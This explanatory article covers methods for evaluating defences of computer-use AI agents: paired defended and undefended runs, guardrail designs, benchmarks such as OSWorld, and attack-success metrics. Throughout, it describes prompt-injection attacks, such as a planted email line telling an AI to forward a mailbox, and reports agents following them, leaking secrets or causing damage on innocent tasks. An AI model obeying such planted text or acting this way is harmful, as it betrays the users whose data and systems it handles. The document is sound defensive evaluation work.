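# Evaluating defences for computer-use agents: comparing runs with and without the defence across agent architectures

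## What is being compared when a computer-use agent is run with and without a defence?

A computer-use agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by looking at a screen and issuing clicks, keystrokes or commands. Anthropic's Claude Cowork and OpenAI's Codex are commercial examples. An agent usually has the same permissions as the person whose account it uses, so one bad step can delete files, send a confidential document to a stranger or spend money. To reduce that risk, developers add defences, which range from a paragraph of safety instructions to a second AI model that inspects every click before it happens.

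To test a defence, researchers run the agent on the same tasks without it (the baseline run) and with it (the defended run), changing nothing else. They compare how often harm occurs and how much ordinary work the agent finishes in these two arms of the comparison. Published comparisons differ in the kind of agent, the kind of harm and the point at which the defence acts, and a result for one combination may not hold for another.

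### One step of an agent at work

Suppose a user asks an agent to save the invoice from a supplier's latest email to a folder called Receipts. The agent's backbone is the AI model that reasons and chooses actions. The software around the model, including prompts, memory, tools and step limits, is the scaffold. The scaffold takes a screenshot of the desktop and sends it to the backbone with the user's request and a short record of earlier steps.

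*Mobile-Agent-v3* (Ye, Zhang et al., 2025) describes the rest of the exchange for GUI-Owl, a screen-control model from Alibaba. The model first writes out its reasoning, for example that the supplier's message is third in the list and has to be opened. It then writes a short conclusion and an action, here a left click at a particular pixel. The scaffold translates the action into a mouse command, the computer executes it, the email opens, and the scaffold takes a new screenshot. To keep the record short, the scaffold typically retains only the last one to three screenshots and the conclusions from earlier steps. The loop repeats until the agent declares the task finished or impossible, or runs out of steps.

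In the notation of Ye and colleagues, one turn of the loop is

$$a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid S_t, H_t)$$

Here $S_t$ is the current screen, $H_t$ is the history, and $\pi$ is the model, which assigns a probability to each available action. The agent samples its action $a_t$ from those probabilities, so two runs from an identical desktop can differ from the first click, even if neither uses a defence. Because each new screen depends on the last action, a small early difference can grow.

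### Three ways to build the agent

The simplest computer-use agents put a general-purpose model in a scaffold that prompts it to reason and then act, a pattern known as ReAct. *MirrorGuard* (Zhang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested its defence on four such agents, two of which used the 2025 models GPT-4.1 and Claude-4-Sonnet as backbones.

Other developers train a single model specifically to control a screen, handling perception, reasoning and action together. Examples are GUI-Owl and ByteDance's UI-TARS-1.5. An agent counts as end-to-end when one model goes from screenshot to action, whether that model is general-purpose or trained for screen control. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (Ding, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) so lists Claude 4.5 Sonnet and UI-TARS-1.5-7B under the same heading, although Zhang and colleagues list general-purpose and screen-control models separately.

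A multi-agent system divides the work. Song, Dai and colleagues (2025) built one such system, *CoAct-1*, from OpenAI models of that year. An orchestrator reads the user's request and sends some subtasks to a programmer, a model that writes and runs scripts, and others to a GUI operator, a model that clicks and types. The GUI operator runs its own loop, in which it receives the subtask and the current screenshot. When it finishes, another model summarises what happened for the orchestrator, and the system clears the operator's memory. An operator working on the invoice might know only that it should open the third email and save the attachment. Operators have less freedom in some other systems. In Agent-S2 and Jedi, as Ding and colleagues ran them, the operator carries out one action at a time.

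The same backbone can be used in more than one build. GUI-Owl works alone or inside a multi-agent system, and Ding and colleagues ran Claude 4.5 Sonnet on its own, as CoAct-1's GUI operator, and as both operator and orchestrator. They left out CoAct-1's programmer, reasoning that it never receives screenshots and so could not notice a visual threat. Naming the model, or even the scaffold, therefore doesn't fully describe what a researcher tested.

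### Where the harm comes from

*OS-Harm*, a 2025 safety benchmark of 150 desktop tasks, sorts harm into three categories, which most later work follows in some form. The first is deliberate misuse, where the user wants something harmful, such as a forged invoice. The second is prompt injection, where someone plants instructions in content that the agent will read, such as a line in a supplier's email telling any AI assistant to forward the whole mailbox. The third is misbehaviour by the model itself, without a malicious user or a planted instruction. *OS-Harm* tested models including o4-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all from 2025. All the models complied with many of the misuse requests, were fairly vulnerable to fixed injections, and occasionally did something unsafe unprompted.

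Researchers have since paid more attention to harmless requests that end in damage. XLANG Lab's *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) describes two cases from tests of recent models. An agent told to push a software project to GitLab, a code-hosting service, also published a secret access key that was in one of the project's files. Another noticed that the disk had about 398 MB free, downloaded 372 MB of audio for a mixing task anyway, and filled the disk. All 300 tasks in OS-BLIND, a benchmark by Ding and colleagues, use requests that look innocent. In some, the environment is dangerous, as when a link leads to a phishing page. In others, the environment looks normal and the agent causes the damage through its own work, for instance by forwarding a document that contains passwords.

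These categories overlap. OS-BLIND includes 50 tasks with misleading pop-ups, which would count as injection in *When Actions Go Off-Task* (Ning, Jones and colleagues, 2026) because an outsider put the text on the screen. For testing a defence, it is more useful to separate the sources of harm by where the warning sign appears. With misuse it is in the request, and with injection it is on the screen. When a harmless request goes wrong, there may be no sign until the agent is about to act, and recognising it takes some foresight about consequences. In Ding and colleagues' pair of runs on one task, Claude 4.5 Sonnet refused when the request stated the harmful aim and complied when the request was innocuous. On this evidence, good results against openly malicious users do not show how well a defence handles the other cases.

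### Where the defences attach

*A Survey on the Safety and Security Threats of Computer-Using Agents* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) groups defences by whether they act on the perception, reasoning or action stage of the agent's loop. Five kinds matter most for the experiments on desktop agents. One is the safety system prompt, and the other four are guardrails in a broad sense, meaning separate checks on the agent's inputs, reasoning or proposed actions.

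| Defence | Where it acts | What it needs from the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Safety system prompt | Standing instructions, before the first step | A text prompt that the tester can edit |
| Input filter | Request or other content, before the backbone reads it | Access to that input |
| Reasoning correction | Between reasoning and action | Visible reasoning, and a way to replace it |
| Action check | Between proposal and execution | The proposed action, the screen and the task |
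| Access rules | At execution | The function behind each action, and its context |

A safety system prompt is the easiest defence to add. It relies on the backbone model to judge what is a threat, so it works only as well as the model applies it throughout the run. An input filter moves that judgement out of the backbone. Chen and colleagues give the example of AutoDroid, a phone agent whose filter masks personal information before the model receives the prompt. A filter that examines only the user's request will not detect a threat when the request is harmless.

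Zhang and colleagues' defence, MirrorGuard, corrects the agent's reasoning. It is a small vision-language model that receives the screenshot, the history and the agent's latest reasoning, and returns a safer version of that reasoning. For example, it might replace a decision to open an attachment with a decision to check the sender first. If the agent produces its reasoning and action in separate calls, the software swaps in the corrected text. If it produces both in one call, MirrorGuard inserts the corrected reasoning as the start of the agent model's answer and lets the model continue from it. This requires the tester to be able to read the reasoning and write into the answer, which a hosted commercial model may not allow.

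An action check runs once the agent has proposed a specific action. Zhang and colleagues describe the crudest version as a monitor that judges whether the action is secure, based on the action itself and what the agent currently observes. If the monitor judges the action insecure, it stops the run. Otherwise, the computer executes the action unchanged. GuardAgent, an earlier defence that they used for comparison, works this way, so a single violation ends the run and the user's task fails. DeAction, the guardrail of Ning and colleagues, gives the agent a chance to correct the action instead. A quick first check passes steps that plainly serve the request, such as opening the mail program to send an email. For anything less clear, a longer analysis looks for planted instructions on the screen, works out what the action means, predicts its consequences and compares them with what the user wanted.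 If the action fails, the agent receives the explanation and proposes another, until one passes or the retries run out. DeAction does not use the agent's reasoning, so testers can attach it to models that keep their reasoning hidden.

Access rules come from operating-system security. *Secure and Efficient Access Control Framework for Computer-Use Agents via Context Space* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents CSAgent, in which developers write rules in advance that tie each function of a program to the circumstances in which it may run. For example, a rule may allow a file to be deleted only if its path matches the one the user named. A system service checks the rule before the function runs. Rules are easier to write for command-line tools and programming interfaces, whose functions are documented, than for clicks, where someone first has to work out which code the button triggers. Gong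 and colleagues assume an honest user, so their rules do not cover deliberate misuse. They reject the common alternative of asking the user to confirm each sensitive action, because people who face constant prompts start approving them without looking.

These mechanisms change a run in different ways. A block shortens the run, while feedback or corrected reasoning leads the agent to take different actions, which may still complete the task or cause harm in another way.

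### OSWorld, the usual test bed

Most of these experiments use OSWorld (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a desktop test environment released with 369 tasks on the Ubuntu operating system. The agent works inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer that it can damage without harming the real one. For each task, a configuration file specifies a saved snapshot of the machine, the files to load and the programs to open, so a researcher can restart the agent from practically the same desktop as often as needed. CSAgent's developers instead tested it on other benchmarks, with phone tasks for the screen-based part.

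When a run ends, a script written for that task inspects the state of the machine. The scripts draw on 134 evaluation functions, and Song and colleagues explain that the benchmark combines these with logical AND and OR. A pass might require that a particular file exist with the right contents and that an email have been sent. The agent can reach the required state by any method, but the scripts don't cover every valid outcome. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) audited 57 OSWorld runs marked as failures and found that 8 were valid solutions.

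A checker that only tests for the requested result will pass a run that leaked a password along the way, so safety benchmarks built on OSWorld need a separate test for harm. *OS-Harm* uses an AI judge to assess both accuracy and safety. For most tasks in OS-BLIND, human experts described which actions count as harmful, and GPT-4o, a 2024 model, compares each run with that description.

Agents have become much better at the original OSWorld tasks. In 2024 the best model that Xie and colleagues tested completed 12.24% of them, against roughly 72% for people. By June 2026 Claude Opus 4.8 had reached 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified, a revised edition. The successor benchmark, *OSWorld 2.0*, is much harder. Its 108 tasks take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours, compared with about two minutes for the old ones, and it awards partial credit through an average of 27 checkpoints per task. Claude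 Opus 4.8 fully completed 20.6% of these tasks in its best configuration, with an average partial score of 54.8%, and GPT-5.5 completed 13.0%. The defence experiments mostly use the older, shorter tasks, so they are weak evidence about runs of several hundred steps.

### The run that did not happen

A guardrail's log records which actions the guardrail stopped, but not whether they would have led to harm. Suppose a guardrail stops an agent from opening a phishing page. Ding and colleagues count such a task as harmful only if the agent goes on to submit personal information. Without the guardrail, the agent might have done that, or it might have closed the page or clicked uselessly until it ran out of steps. The guardrail prevented harm only in the first case. A harmless defended run with no blocked actions is also ambiguous, because the agent may have avoided harm through its own caution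 or through incompetence.

The question is therefore causal: what would have happened on the same task had the defence been absent? Let $p_i(0)$ be the probability that task $i$ ends in harm without the defence, and $p_i(1)$ the probability with it. The effect of the defence on that task is

$$\Delta_i = p_i(0) - p_i(1)$$

and the quantity of interest is usually the average of $\Delta_i$ over all tasks. No single run reveals either probability. It gives one outcome, harm or no harm, in one arm. The baseline run stands in for the missing alternative, and OSWorld's snapshots make it a fairly good stand-in, because both arms can start from the same desktop. From the first sampled action onwards, though, the two runs are free to diverge for reasons that have nothing to do with the defence.

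## How should the paired runs be set up?

Careful setup can remove most causes of differences between paired runs other than chance and the defence itself, so a difference between the arms is evidence of the defence's effect. Several of the best-documented examples use tool-calling agents, which act through programmed functions instead of a screen, but the same design works for agents that click and type.

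### Four cells for each agent

In the invoice task, the supplier's email may or may not contain a planted instruction, and the defence may be on or off. Each agent should attempt the same user tasks in all four combinations, or cells.

| Cell | What it measures | What stays unknown without it |
|---|---|---|
| No attack, defence off | Ordinary work the agent completes | Whether failures in the defended runs come from the defence or from the agent's own limits |
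| No attack, defence on | Ordinary work that survives the defence | Whether the defence obstructs legitimate tasks |
| Attack, defence off | How often the attack works on the unprotected agent | Whether there was any harm to prevent |
| Attack, defence on | Remaining harm, and work completed despite the attack | Whether the defence reduces harm at all |

A small experiment in *CT0* (2026) shows why the clean cells matter. An agent built on S2, a cybersecurity model, attempted 32 tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt injections against tool-calling agents. Each task also had two attacked versions. Without a guardrail, the attacker succeeded in 16 of the 64 attacked runs. A guardrail built on a companion model, S1, cut that to 4, but the agent completed only 13 of the 32 clean tasks with it, against 23 without. A simpler guardrail that matched fixed text patterns stopped every attack,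 but the agent finished the user's task in only 18 of the 64 attacked runs, against 42 without a guardrail. For the attacked cells, evaluators therefore need to record whether the agent completed the user's task as well as whether the attack succeeded.

Researchers can't infer a defence's effect on harmless tasks from its security score. *Ajar* (2026) ran 97 harmless tasks with and without each defence, using the same agent and code. Two defences that left almost the same amount of unnecessary permission open differed by 37 percentage points in how much they reduced task completion.

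*AgentCanary* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured task success only on tasks that carried a risk. Adding a defence called Shield to an agent built on GLM-5, a 2026 model, reduced unsafe outcomes on one set of injection tasks from 9.4% to 5.0%, but task success also fell, from 96.1% to 85.1%. Task success may have fallen because Shield ended runs when it detected an injection, or because it interferes with ordinary work even when there is no attack. Comparing runs without attacks, with Shield on and off, would distinguish between these explanations.

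When there is no attacker, "attack present" means that the hazard is present. If the danger is that the agent forwards a document containing passwords, the clean version of the task uses the same document without the passwords. Deliberate misuse tasks have no clean version, because the harmful request is the whole task. For these, the researcher needs a separate set of ordinary requests for the clean cells, and leaves the entry for completed work blank in the attacked cells.

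The two baseline cells are worth running on a few tasks first, because a defence has nothing to prevent if the attack hardly ever works. *SafeMCP* (2026) describes this problem with GPT-4o, a 2024 model whose own caution often suppressed the behaviour that one benchmark tries to provoke, so the test also included Gemini 2.0 Flash. In the MirrorGuard experiments, the problem was in the clean cells. Qwen2.5-VL-72B, one of the backbones, completed only about 4.4% of tasks on the benchmark's leaderboard, so Zhang and colleagues counted wrongly blocked tasks instead of completed ones. Current agents complete far more of the older desktop tasks, so a new study can count completed tasks.

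Pilot runs should not double as baseline runs. If a researcher keeps only the tasks on which the attack worked in a single pilot run, the attack will on average work less often in the next run, even with no defence. Tasks used to build the defence should also be left out of the test. In *ActGov*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) refine their defence's rules using ordinary task records and attacks that earlier versions failed to stop. The tester should freeze such rules before measuring them on tasks that were not used to write them.

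### What stays the same in both arms

A write-up should define "defence off" by listing any protections that stayed on. *NRT-Bench* (2026), which tests AI operators in simulated control rooms, has a baseline that switches off all ten optional guardrails but keeps a rule-based action classifier and a simulated approval console running. This is a reasonable baseline, though comparing against it measures only what the guardrails add to those two protections. On a desktop, the equivalent protections are the model provider's own filters, confirmation dialogs in the applications and any safety paragraph in the scaffold's stock prompt.

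If two defences might overlap, the researcher can test the agent with neither, with each alone, and with both. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) reports tests of three defences and the undefended agent, each with and without a prompt that repeats the user's task after every batch of tool results.

Everything else should match:

- The model version, down to its dated identifier. The tests in *Formal Policy Enforcement* used gpt-4o-2024-08-06 and version 1.2.2 of AgentDojo. If a guardrail uses a model, that version needs recording too.
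- The scaffold, including its prompts, its tools and the number of old screenshots it keeps.
- The wording of the task, character for character.
- The starting snapshot, including open windows, logged-in accounts and the system clock.
- Step and time limits. A slow guardrail uses up a wall-clock limit faster, so a limit on the agent's actions is usually fairer, with time recorded separately. The tester also has to decide in advance whether a blocked proposal counts as a step. Step limits raise further problems in comparisons between end-to-end and multi-agent systems on OS-BLIND.
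- Sampling settings, such as temperature (how much randomness goes into each choice) and the allowance for reasoning.
- The attack's text, position and timing. An attacker who re-tunes the attack for each arm poses a different question, which needs its own experiment.
- The scoring script or AI judge.

Small technical repairs can change baseline scores. *SafeMCP* reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet would not work with one benchmark through the testers' connection. After the testers patched the software, the model's baseline scores differed substantially from the benchmark's original ones, and they excluded that combination. Comparing the baseline with known scores is an easy way to catch such faults.

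### Keeping the starting point fixed

A snapshot restores only the virtual machine. Suppose the invoice task uses a live webmail account. If the baseline agent follows the planted instruction and forwards the mailbox, the defended agent starts with the forwarded message in the Sent folder. The mail provider could also flag odd activity during the first run and require a password in the second. Live websites can change their prices, layouts and pop-ups between runs regardless of what the agent does.

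Li and colleagues avoid this by building each task's environment from scratch. In one of their examples, the user asks for a summary of an email about holiday arrangements. Before the agent starts, software creates the inbox, the email with its hidden instruction, a file of bank credentials and a simulated bank account, so that the attack can succeed. The agent works inside a temporary container, an isolated software environment that takes fewer computing resources to restart than a full virtual machine. For attacks that unfold over several sessions, the container keeps its files and memory until the task ends. This setup is less realistic, however, because a simulated bank may lack the clutter and surprises of a real one.

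The model itself can also change between the two arms, because a provider may update a hosted model or the system that serves it. *Outcome Monitors* (Panthi and Abdelfattah, 2026) illustrates the risk. It studies faulty tool results, which are not a security problem, but it has the same design. With DeepSeek V4 Flash as the backbone, the baseline completed 12 of 57 tasks, and a version that attached a warning to every tool result completed 20. When both arms were later repeated on the same tasks, the baseline completed 17 and the warned version 19, so the gain shrank from eight tasks to two. Repeating only the warned arm and reusing the old baseline would have shown a gain of seven. The counts alone can't show whether the provider had changed something or the difference was due to chance, but running a fresh baseline alongside the other arm at least removes the first possibility.

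For that reason, the arms should alternate in time. Finishing all the baseline runs in one week and all the defended runs in the next leaves any change at the provider mixed up with the effect of the defence. For each task, a workable routine is:

1. Draw a random order for the four cells.
2. Restore the snapshot, add the attack if the cell calls for it, set the defence on or off, and run the agent.
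3. Run the other three cells as soon as possible afterwards, restoring the snapshot each time.
4. Check the logs to confirm that the attack was in place and the defence was working.
5. If the machine or the provider failed, repeat all four cells, following a rule written before the study began.

The log check is easy to skip. After one experiment, Panthi and Abdelfattah found that only 58% of their planted faults had reached the intended tool. They discarded the results and reran the experiment with better targeting. They disclosed that they had already seen the first outcomes when they settled on the new procedure.

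### What else does the defence change?

Some defences also help the agent with its task. Feedback such as DeAction's gives it extra attempts, and the explanation may supply reasoning that the backbone lacked. The outcome then depends partly on the guardrail's model, so a result applies to the mechanism and that model together. In *CT0*, replacing the S1 guardrail with one built on S2 left 2 successful attacks out of 64 and 22 completed clean tasks out of 32, much better than S1 on both counts. Similarly, in *Ajar*, the same permission-granting defence left 25 of 609 possible attack targets open when Sonnet 5 made the decisions and 39 when Haiku 4.5 did.

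The testers in the *SafeMCP* experiments tried to remove this kind of help. RL-Guard, one of the rival guardrails, normally gives the agent hints for reflection, and they took these out so that every guardrail would act only from outside the agent. This makes the blocking decisions easier to compare, but the result no longer describes RL-Guard as people would use it.

Hong, She and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, encountered the problem through tool parameters. They tested symbolic guardrails, which are rules in ordinary program code that reject any forbidden tool call. Their agents ran on GPT-4o (2024) and GPT-5 (2025) and were given 50 airline customer service tasks, 100 in-car assistant tasks and 300 medical records tasks.

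For the airline and car tasks, the baseline used each benchmark's own tools, and the guardrail condition wrapped the same tools in checks. Both conditions kept the full written policy in the system prompt. But some checks needed information that the original tools did not take as input. The baseline tool for cancelling a ticket takes only the ticket's identifier, whereas the guardrail version also requires the user's identifier, to confirm who owns the ticket. Six of the 16 airline tools, six of the eight medical tools and none of the car tools gained parameters in this way.

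Hong and colleagues also wanted to count rule violations in the baseline, so they left the guardrails running there but set them to record violations without blocking anything. When a check needed a missing parameter, they paused the run, went back to the moment before the tool call, and asked the model again with that parameter added to the list. If the model made the same call and supplied the extra value, they used that value to judge the call. Then they returned to the original call and let the run continue unchanged. If the model could not supply the value, they classed the run as unsafe. If it chose a different call, they tried up to five more times before marking the outcome unknown.

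On the airline tasks, 52% of baseline runs with GPT-4o broke at least one rule. With GPT-5, 20% did, and another 10% were unknown. The guardrail runs could not have any violations, because the code that defines a violation also blocks it. Task completion is therefore more informative. With the guardrail, it rose from 36% to 48% for GPT-4o and from 68% to 70% for GPT-5, but neither change was statistically significant. On the car tasks, GPT-5's completion rate rose from 59% to 72%, a statistically significant increase.

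The replay protects the count of violations but not the comparison of completed work on the airline and medical tasks. In those tasks the guarded agent still sees longer parameter lists, and a request for the user's identifier may by itself prompt the agent to check who the user is. Results from the medical tasks suggest that such effects can be large. Hong and colleagues added a third condition there, which replaced the eight purpose-built tools with two generic commands for sending web requests. GPT-5 broke rules in 39% of runs with the generic commands and 23% with the purpose-built tools, although neither condition blocked anything.

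### Control runs

An always-allow guardrail would settle the question about parameters. It approves every action but keeps the rest of the defence, including the extra parameters, the delay and any second model call. If harm or completed work still differs from the runs without the defence, those remaining parts are responsible. In the airline experiment, the agent would get the longer parameter lists, with the checks set to record only.

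Guardrails can be sensitive to presentation too. In *Shortcut Sensitivity in Agent-Safety Evaluations*, Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026) tested guardrail models on several versions of the same 64 recorded steps. Replacing the tools' names with meaningless labels raised the share of steps blocked by about 11 percentage points for Claude Haiku 4.5 and about one point for GPT-5.6 Luna. They included a placebo version that differed from the original only in blank space, and they interleaved three calls per version because a hosted model can answer differently to identical input. A researcher who renames or reformats tools to fit a defence needs the same kind of check.

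Another control gives the baseline agent the extra computation that the defence uses, for instance through a longer reasoning allowance or a generic instruction to review each action. Panthi and Abdelfattah tried versions of both with two DeepSeek V4 models. With an allowance of 8,192 tokens of reasoning (a token is a short piece of text), the baseline still completed 27 of 160 tasks. In a separate comparison, the baseline completed 29 of 160 tasks, rising to 35 with an added reviewer model and 53 with the monitor's short notes. The reviewer increased the cost by 498% and the notes increased it by 7%. Extra computation evidently does not explain the notes' effect, although the reviewer was adapted from someone else's system and a better-tuned one might have done more.

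Ablation means removing one part of a defence at a time. Panthi and Abdelfattah's notes combined a warning with a list of tools the agent could try instead. Across the two models, the agent completed 29 of 114 tasks with no note, 30 with the warning alone and 43 with both. Nearly all the detectable improvement came from adding the list. For a guardrail like DeAction, the obvious ablation is a version that blocks the action and lets the agent try again but withholds the explanation, which would show how much the explanation contributes.

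### Repeating the comparison on another agent

Every agent needs its own baseline, because Li and colleagues' results show that one taken from another agent can be badly misleading. They ran identical tasks on three agent frameworks (called scaffolds here), OpenClaw, Hermes and NanoClaw, with eight openly available models, mostly from 2026. These agents work mainly through files, commands and online services. The same AI judge, Claude Opus 4.6, scored every run from 0 to 100, mostly on whether harm occurred, with smaller weights for recognising the attack and finishing the task.

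The three scaffolds had similar average scores across the models, at 51.8, 50.4 and 52.3, but individual models' scores varied much more between scaffolds. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 59.0 on OpenClaw and 43.8 on Hermes, while GLM-5 scored 62.3 and 71.7. Li and colleagues traced part of DeepSeek's lower score on Hermes to stricter tool permissions, which made the model's exploratory tool calls fail early.

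Defences attach to the scaffold as plug-ins, so a researcher can add one without changing the tasks, environment or scoring. Li and colleagues tested three defences, ClawKeeper, SecureClaw and Shield, on five of the models. ClawKeeper and Shield mostly raised scores by two to eight points, while SecureClaw made little difference overall and lowered some scores. Changing the scaffold could move a model's score by more than the defences did. Li and colleagues tested the defences only on OpenClaw, so the experiment doesn't show whether the gains would carry over to Hermes or NanoClaw.

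### How many runs, and what to cut

A modest study might use 100 tasks, four cells, three repeats and two agents. If each run takes 15 steps of about 28 seconds, which is an assumption to replace with pilot timings, the total is

$$100 \times 4 \times 3 \times 2 = 2{,}400 \text{ runs}$$

$$\frac{2{,}400 \times 15 \times 28}{3{,}600} = 280 \text{ machine-hours}$$

Ten virtual machines working in parallel would finish in 28 hours, provided the model provider allows that many simultaneous requests. The defence may also slow the runs considerably. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) measures this slowdown as a latency ratio, the average duration of a guarded run divided by that of an unguarded one. With a ratio of two, the defended half of the study would take 280 machine-hours instead of 140, for a total of 420.

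Cost also matters. Hong and colleagues paid roughly $80 for each pass through a benchmark. The study above requires 24 passes through its 100 tasks, which would cost about $1,900 at that price. Long runs with many screenshots could cost considerably more.

The second agent is the first thing to cut, because dropping it halves the number of runs and the only loss is that the conclusion covers one agent. Going from three repeats to two cuts the remaining runs by a third but makes the results somewhat less precise. Control runs don't need every task. A control that runs an always-allow guardrail on 30 tasks, with and without the attack, three times on each of two agents, takes 360 runs or 42 hours.

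Dropping the clean runs, which contain no attack, would also halve the cost, but a guardrail that blocks everything would then look perfect. Reusing a published baseline would save just as much, but the baseline would come from someone else's scaffold, model version and date. The study should keep fresh baselines and all four cells (with and without the defence, on clean and attacked tasks), even if it has to shrink to 50 tasks and one agent.

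## Which numbers show whether runs became safer?

The usual safety figure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attacked or hazardous tasks in which the specified harm occurs:

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{\text{runs in which the harm occurred}}{\text{runs counted}}$$

Published studies define both the numerator and the denominator of the attack success rate (ASR) differently. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that claims about which system is safer often rest on ASRs that don't measure the same thing.

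### What counts as a success, and out of how many?

Suppose the planted instruction in the invoice task tells the agent to forward the whole mailbox. The agent opens a forwarding window, types the attacker's address and then can't find the send button. This would count as a successful attack in some studies but not in others.

WASP, a benchmark of injections against web agents, has two attack success rates (ASRs). *Meta-SecAlign* (2025) describes the intermediate ASR as counting any run in which the injection diverts the agent at some point, and the end-to-end ASR as counting only runs in which the agent completes the attacker's task. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) uses the looser count, to err on the side of caution. *I Think, Therefore I Attack* (2026) uses a strict one. In one of its tasks, an attack counts only if the agent opens a connection to the attacker's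 machine and the secrets are read.

Papers also differ in which runs they include in the denominator of the attack success rate (ASR). *MetaPI* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) reports a net ASR over all attacks and an effective ASR that excludes runs confirmed never to have reached the injection. *MobileWorldSafety* (2026), a benchmark for phone agents, likewise excludes runs in which the agent wasn't capable enough to reach the injection. It also counts partly completed harm as a successful attack.

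These choices matter a lot. Take 100 invented runs, of which 80 reach the supplier's email, 50 begin forwarding the mailbox and 20 finish:

| | Out of all 100 runs | Out of the 80 that reached the email |
|---|---|---|
| Harm begun | 50% | 62.5% |
| Harm completed | 20% | 25% |

All four figures have appeared in print under the name ASR or something close to it.

When a run includes a defence, evaluators also have to decide whether to count harm that occurs after the defence intervenes. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) separately measures whether the agent reaches the attacker's page, interacts with it and meets the condition for harm, but counts interaction and harm only if they happen before the defence first intervenes. This rule suits a guardrail that ends the run. If the guardrail sends feedback instead, the agent could receive a warning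 and still cause harm later, and the rule would exclude that harm.

### Absolute and relative reduction

The absolute reduction is the ASR without the defence minus the ASR with it. The relative reduction divides that difference by the ASR without the defence:

$$\text{absolute} = \text{ASR}_0 - \text{ASR}_1 \qquad \text{relative} = \frac{\text{ASR}_0 - \text{ASR}_1}{\text{ASR}_0}$$

In an invented example, defence A cuts one agent's attack success rate from 60% to 30%, and defence B cuts another agent's from 10% to 2%. A has the larger absolute reduction (30 percentage points against 8), but B has the larger relative reduction (80% against 50%).

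Absolute and relative reductions can rank two defences differently only if their baseline ASRs differ. The absolute reduction is the number of harmful runs prevented per hundred attacked runs, so it depends heavily on how vulnerable the agent was without the defence. The relative reduction transfers more easily from one agent to another, but it can make a tiny change look impressive, because going from two harmful runs to one is a 50% reduction. Readers can calculate both if a study reports the ASR with and without the defence.

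### Refusing is different from failing

An agent can have a low ASR because it refuses to cause harm or because it tries and fails. The attempted rate helps distinguish these cases. It is the share of hazardous tasks on which the agent proceeds without explicitly refusing. When the hazard is an injection, "proceeds" means acting on the planted instruction, so an agent that overlooks the instruction and continues the user's task has not attempted the attack.

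*VPI-Bench* (Cao, Lim and colleagues, 2025) reports how often each agent attempted a malicious task and how often it completed one. Its 306 test cases use working replicas of Amazon, Booking.com, BBC News, a messaging service and an email client. The user requests an ordinary task, such as replying to messages, and a pop-up, chat message or email contains an instruction to do something else, such as upload a private file. Three AI models review the log of each run, and their majority vote determines whether the agent attempted the malicious task and whether it completed it. On 100 logs that the researchers labelled by hand, the vote matched their labels for attempts in 98 cases and for completion in 95.

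These are some of the results, with the main agents' figures averaged over three runs. All the models date from 2024 or 2025.

| Agent and site | Attempted | Completed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, full computer access, BBC | 1.1% | 0.0% |
| UI-TARS 7B, Amazon | 79.0% | 0.0% |
| UI-TARS 7B, messaging | 70.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, full computer access, Amazon | 47.8% | 31.7% |
| GPT-4o, browser only, BBC | 94.7% | 49.1% |
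| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, browser only, BBC | 100.0% | 96.5% |

The first three rows all have a success rate of zero, but for different reasons. Claude 3.5 Sonnet almost never acted on the injection. UI-TARS usually tried to, but lacked the ability to finish. In one run it read a request for the user's bank details, said it would check its notes for the account number, and never opened them. The same agent could be dangerous with a more capable backbone model. A researcher who counted only completed attacks would conclude that UI-TARS was perfectly safe and that adding a defence to it achieved nothing.

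An agent can have a low attempted rate without noticing the attacks. With full computer access, Claude 3.7 Sonnet left 61.5% of the email attacks unattempted, yet Cao and colleagues classed fewer than 16% of its email runs as recognising the attack. In most of the others, it didn't act on the email. An agent may also seem to resist an injection only because following it is too much work. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026) points out that many ordinary WASP tasks take one or two steps, while some of the injected ones take many.

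In *RedTeamCUA* (Liao, Jones and colleagues, 2025), the agent with the higher attempted rate had the lower attack success rate (ASR), so which agent looks safer depends on the rate used. The benchmark has 864 attacks that start on a web page and target the user's desktop, inside a virtual machine based on OSWorld. GPT-4o judges whether the agent attempted the harm, and a script checks whether it occurred. Claude 3.5 Sonnet in a generic scaffold had an attempted rate of 64.3% and an ASR of 41.4%. The version with Anthropic's own computer-use tools had an attempted rate of 74.4% and an ASR of 31.2%. The cap of ten steps per run may explain part of this, because the generic scaffold can combine several clicks and keystrokes in one step and the specialised version can't.

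### Starting at the injection or running the whole task

An agent also can't follow an instruction it never reaches. For an injection, ASR over all runs is therefore a product of three shares:

$$\text{ASR} = P(\text{exposed}) \times P(\text{attempted} \mid \text{exposed}) \times P(\text{completed} \mid \text{attempted})$$

Exposure means the agent reached the harmful content during the run. Liao and colleagues noticed in early trials that GPT-4o often failed to find the page with the injection, which made it look more robust than it was. They therefore built two settings. In the decoupled setting, scripted actions take the agent straight to the injected content before the test begins. In the end-to-end setting, the agent starts from the ordinary desktop and must find the content itself, with up to 50 steps instead of the decoupled setting's ten.

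The evaluation covered 50 tasks in both settings. OpenAI's Operator (2025) appears twice because it asks the user for approval before critical actions and when it suspects an injection. In the version "with checks", an attack counts as failed if one of these requests interrupts it. This assumes an attentive user who always refuses. In the version "without checks", the user approves every request.

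| Agent | ASR starting at the injection | ASR over the whole task |
|---|---|---|
| Operator, with checks | 46% | 10% |
| Operator, without checks | 94% | 42% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, computer-use version | 100% | 50% |

The decoupled figure estimates how the agent responds once it has seen the malicious text. The whole-task figure is closer to what a user would experience, but it falls whenever the agent fails to reach that text.

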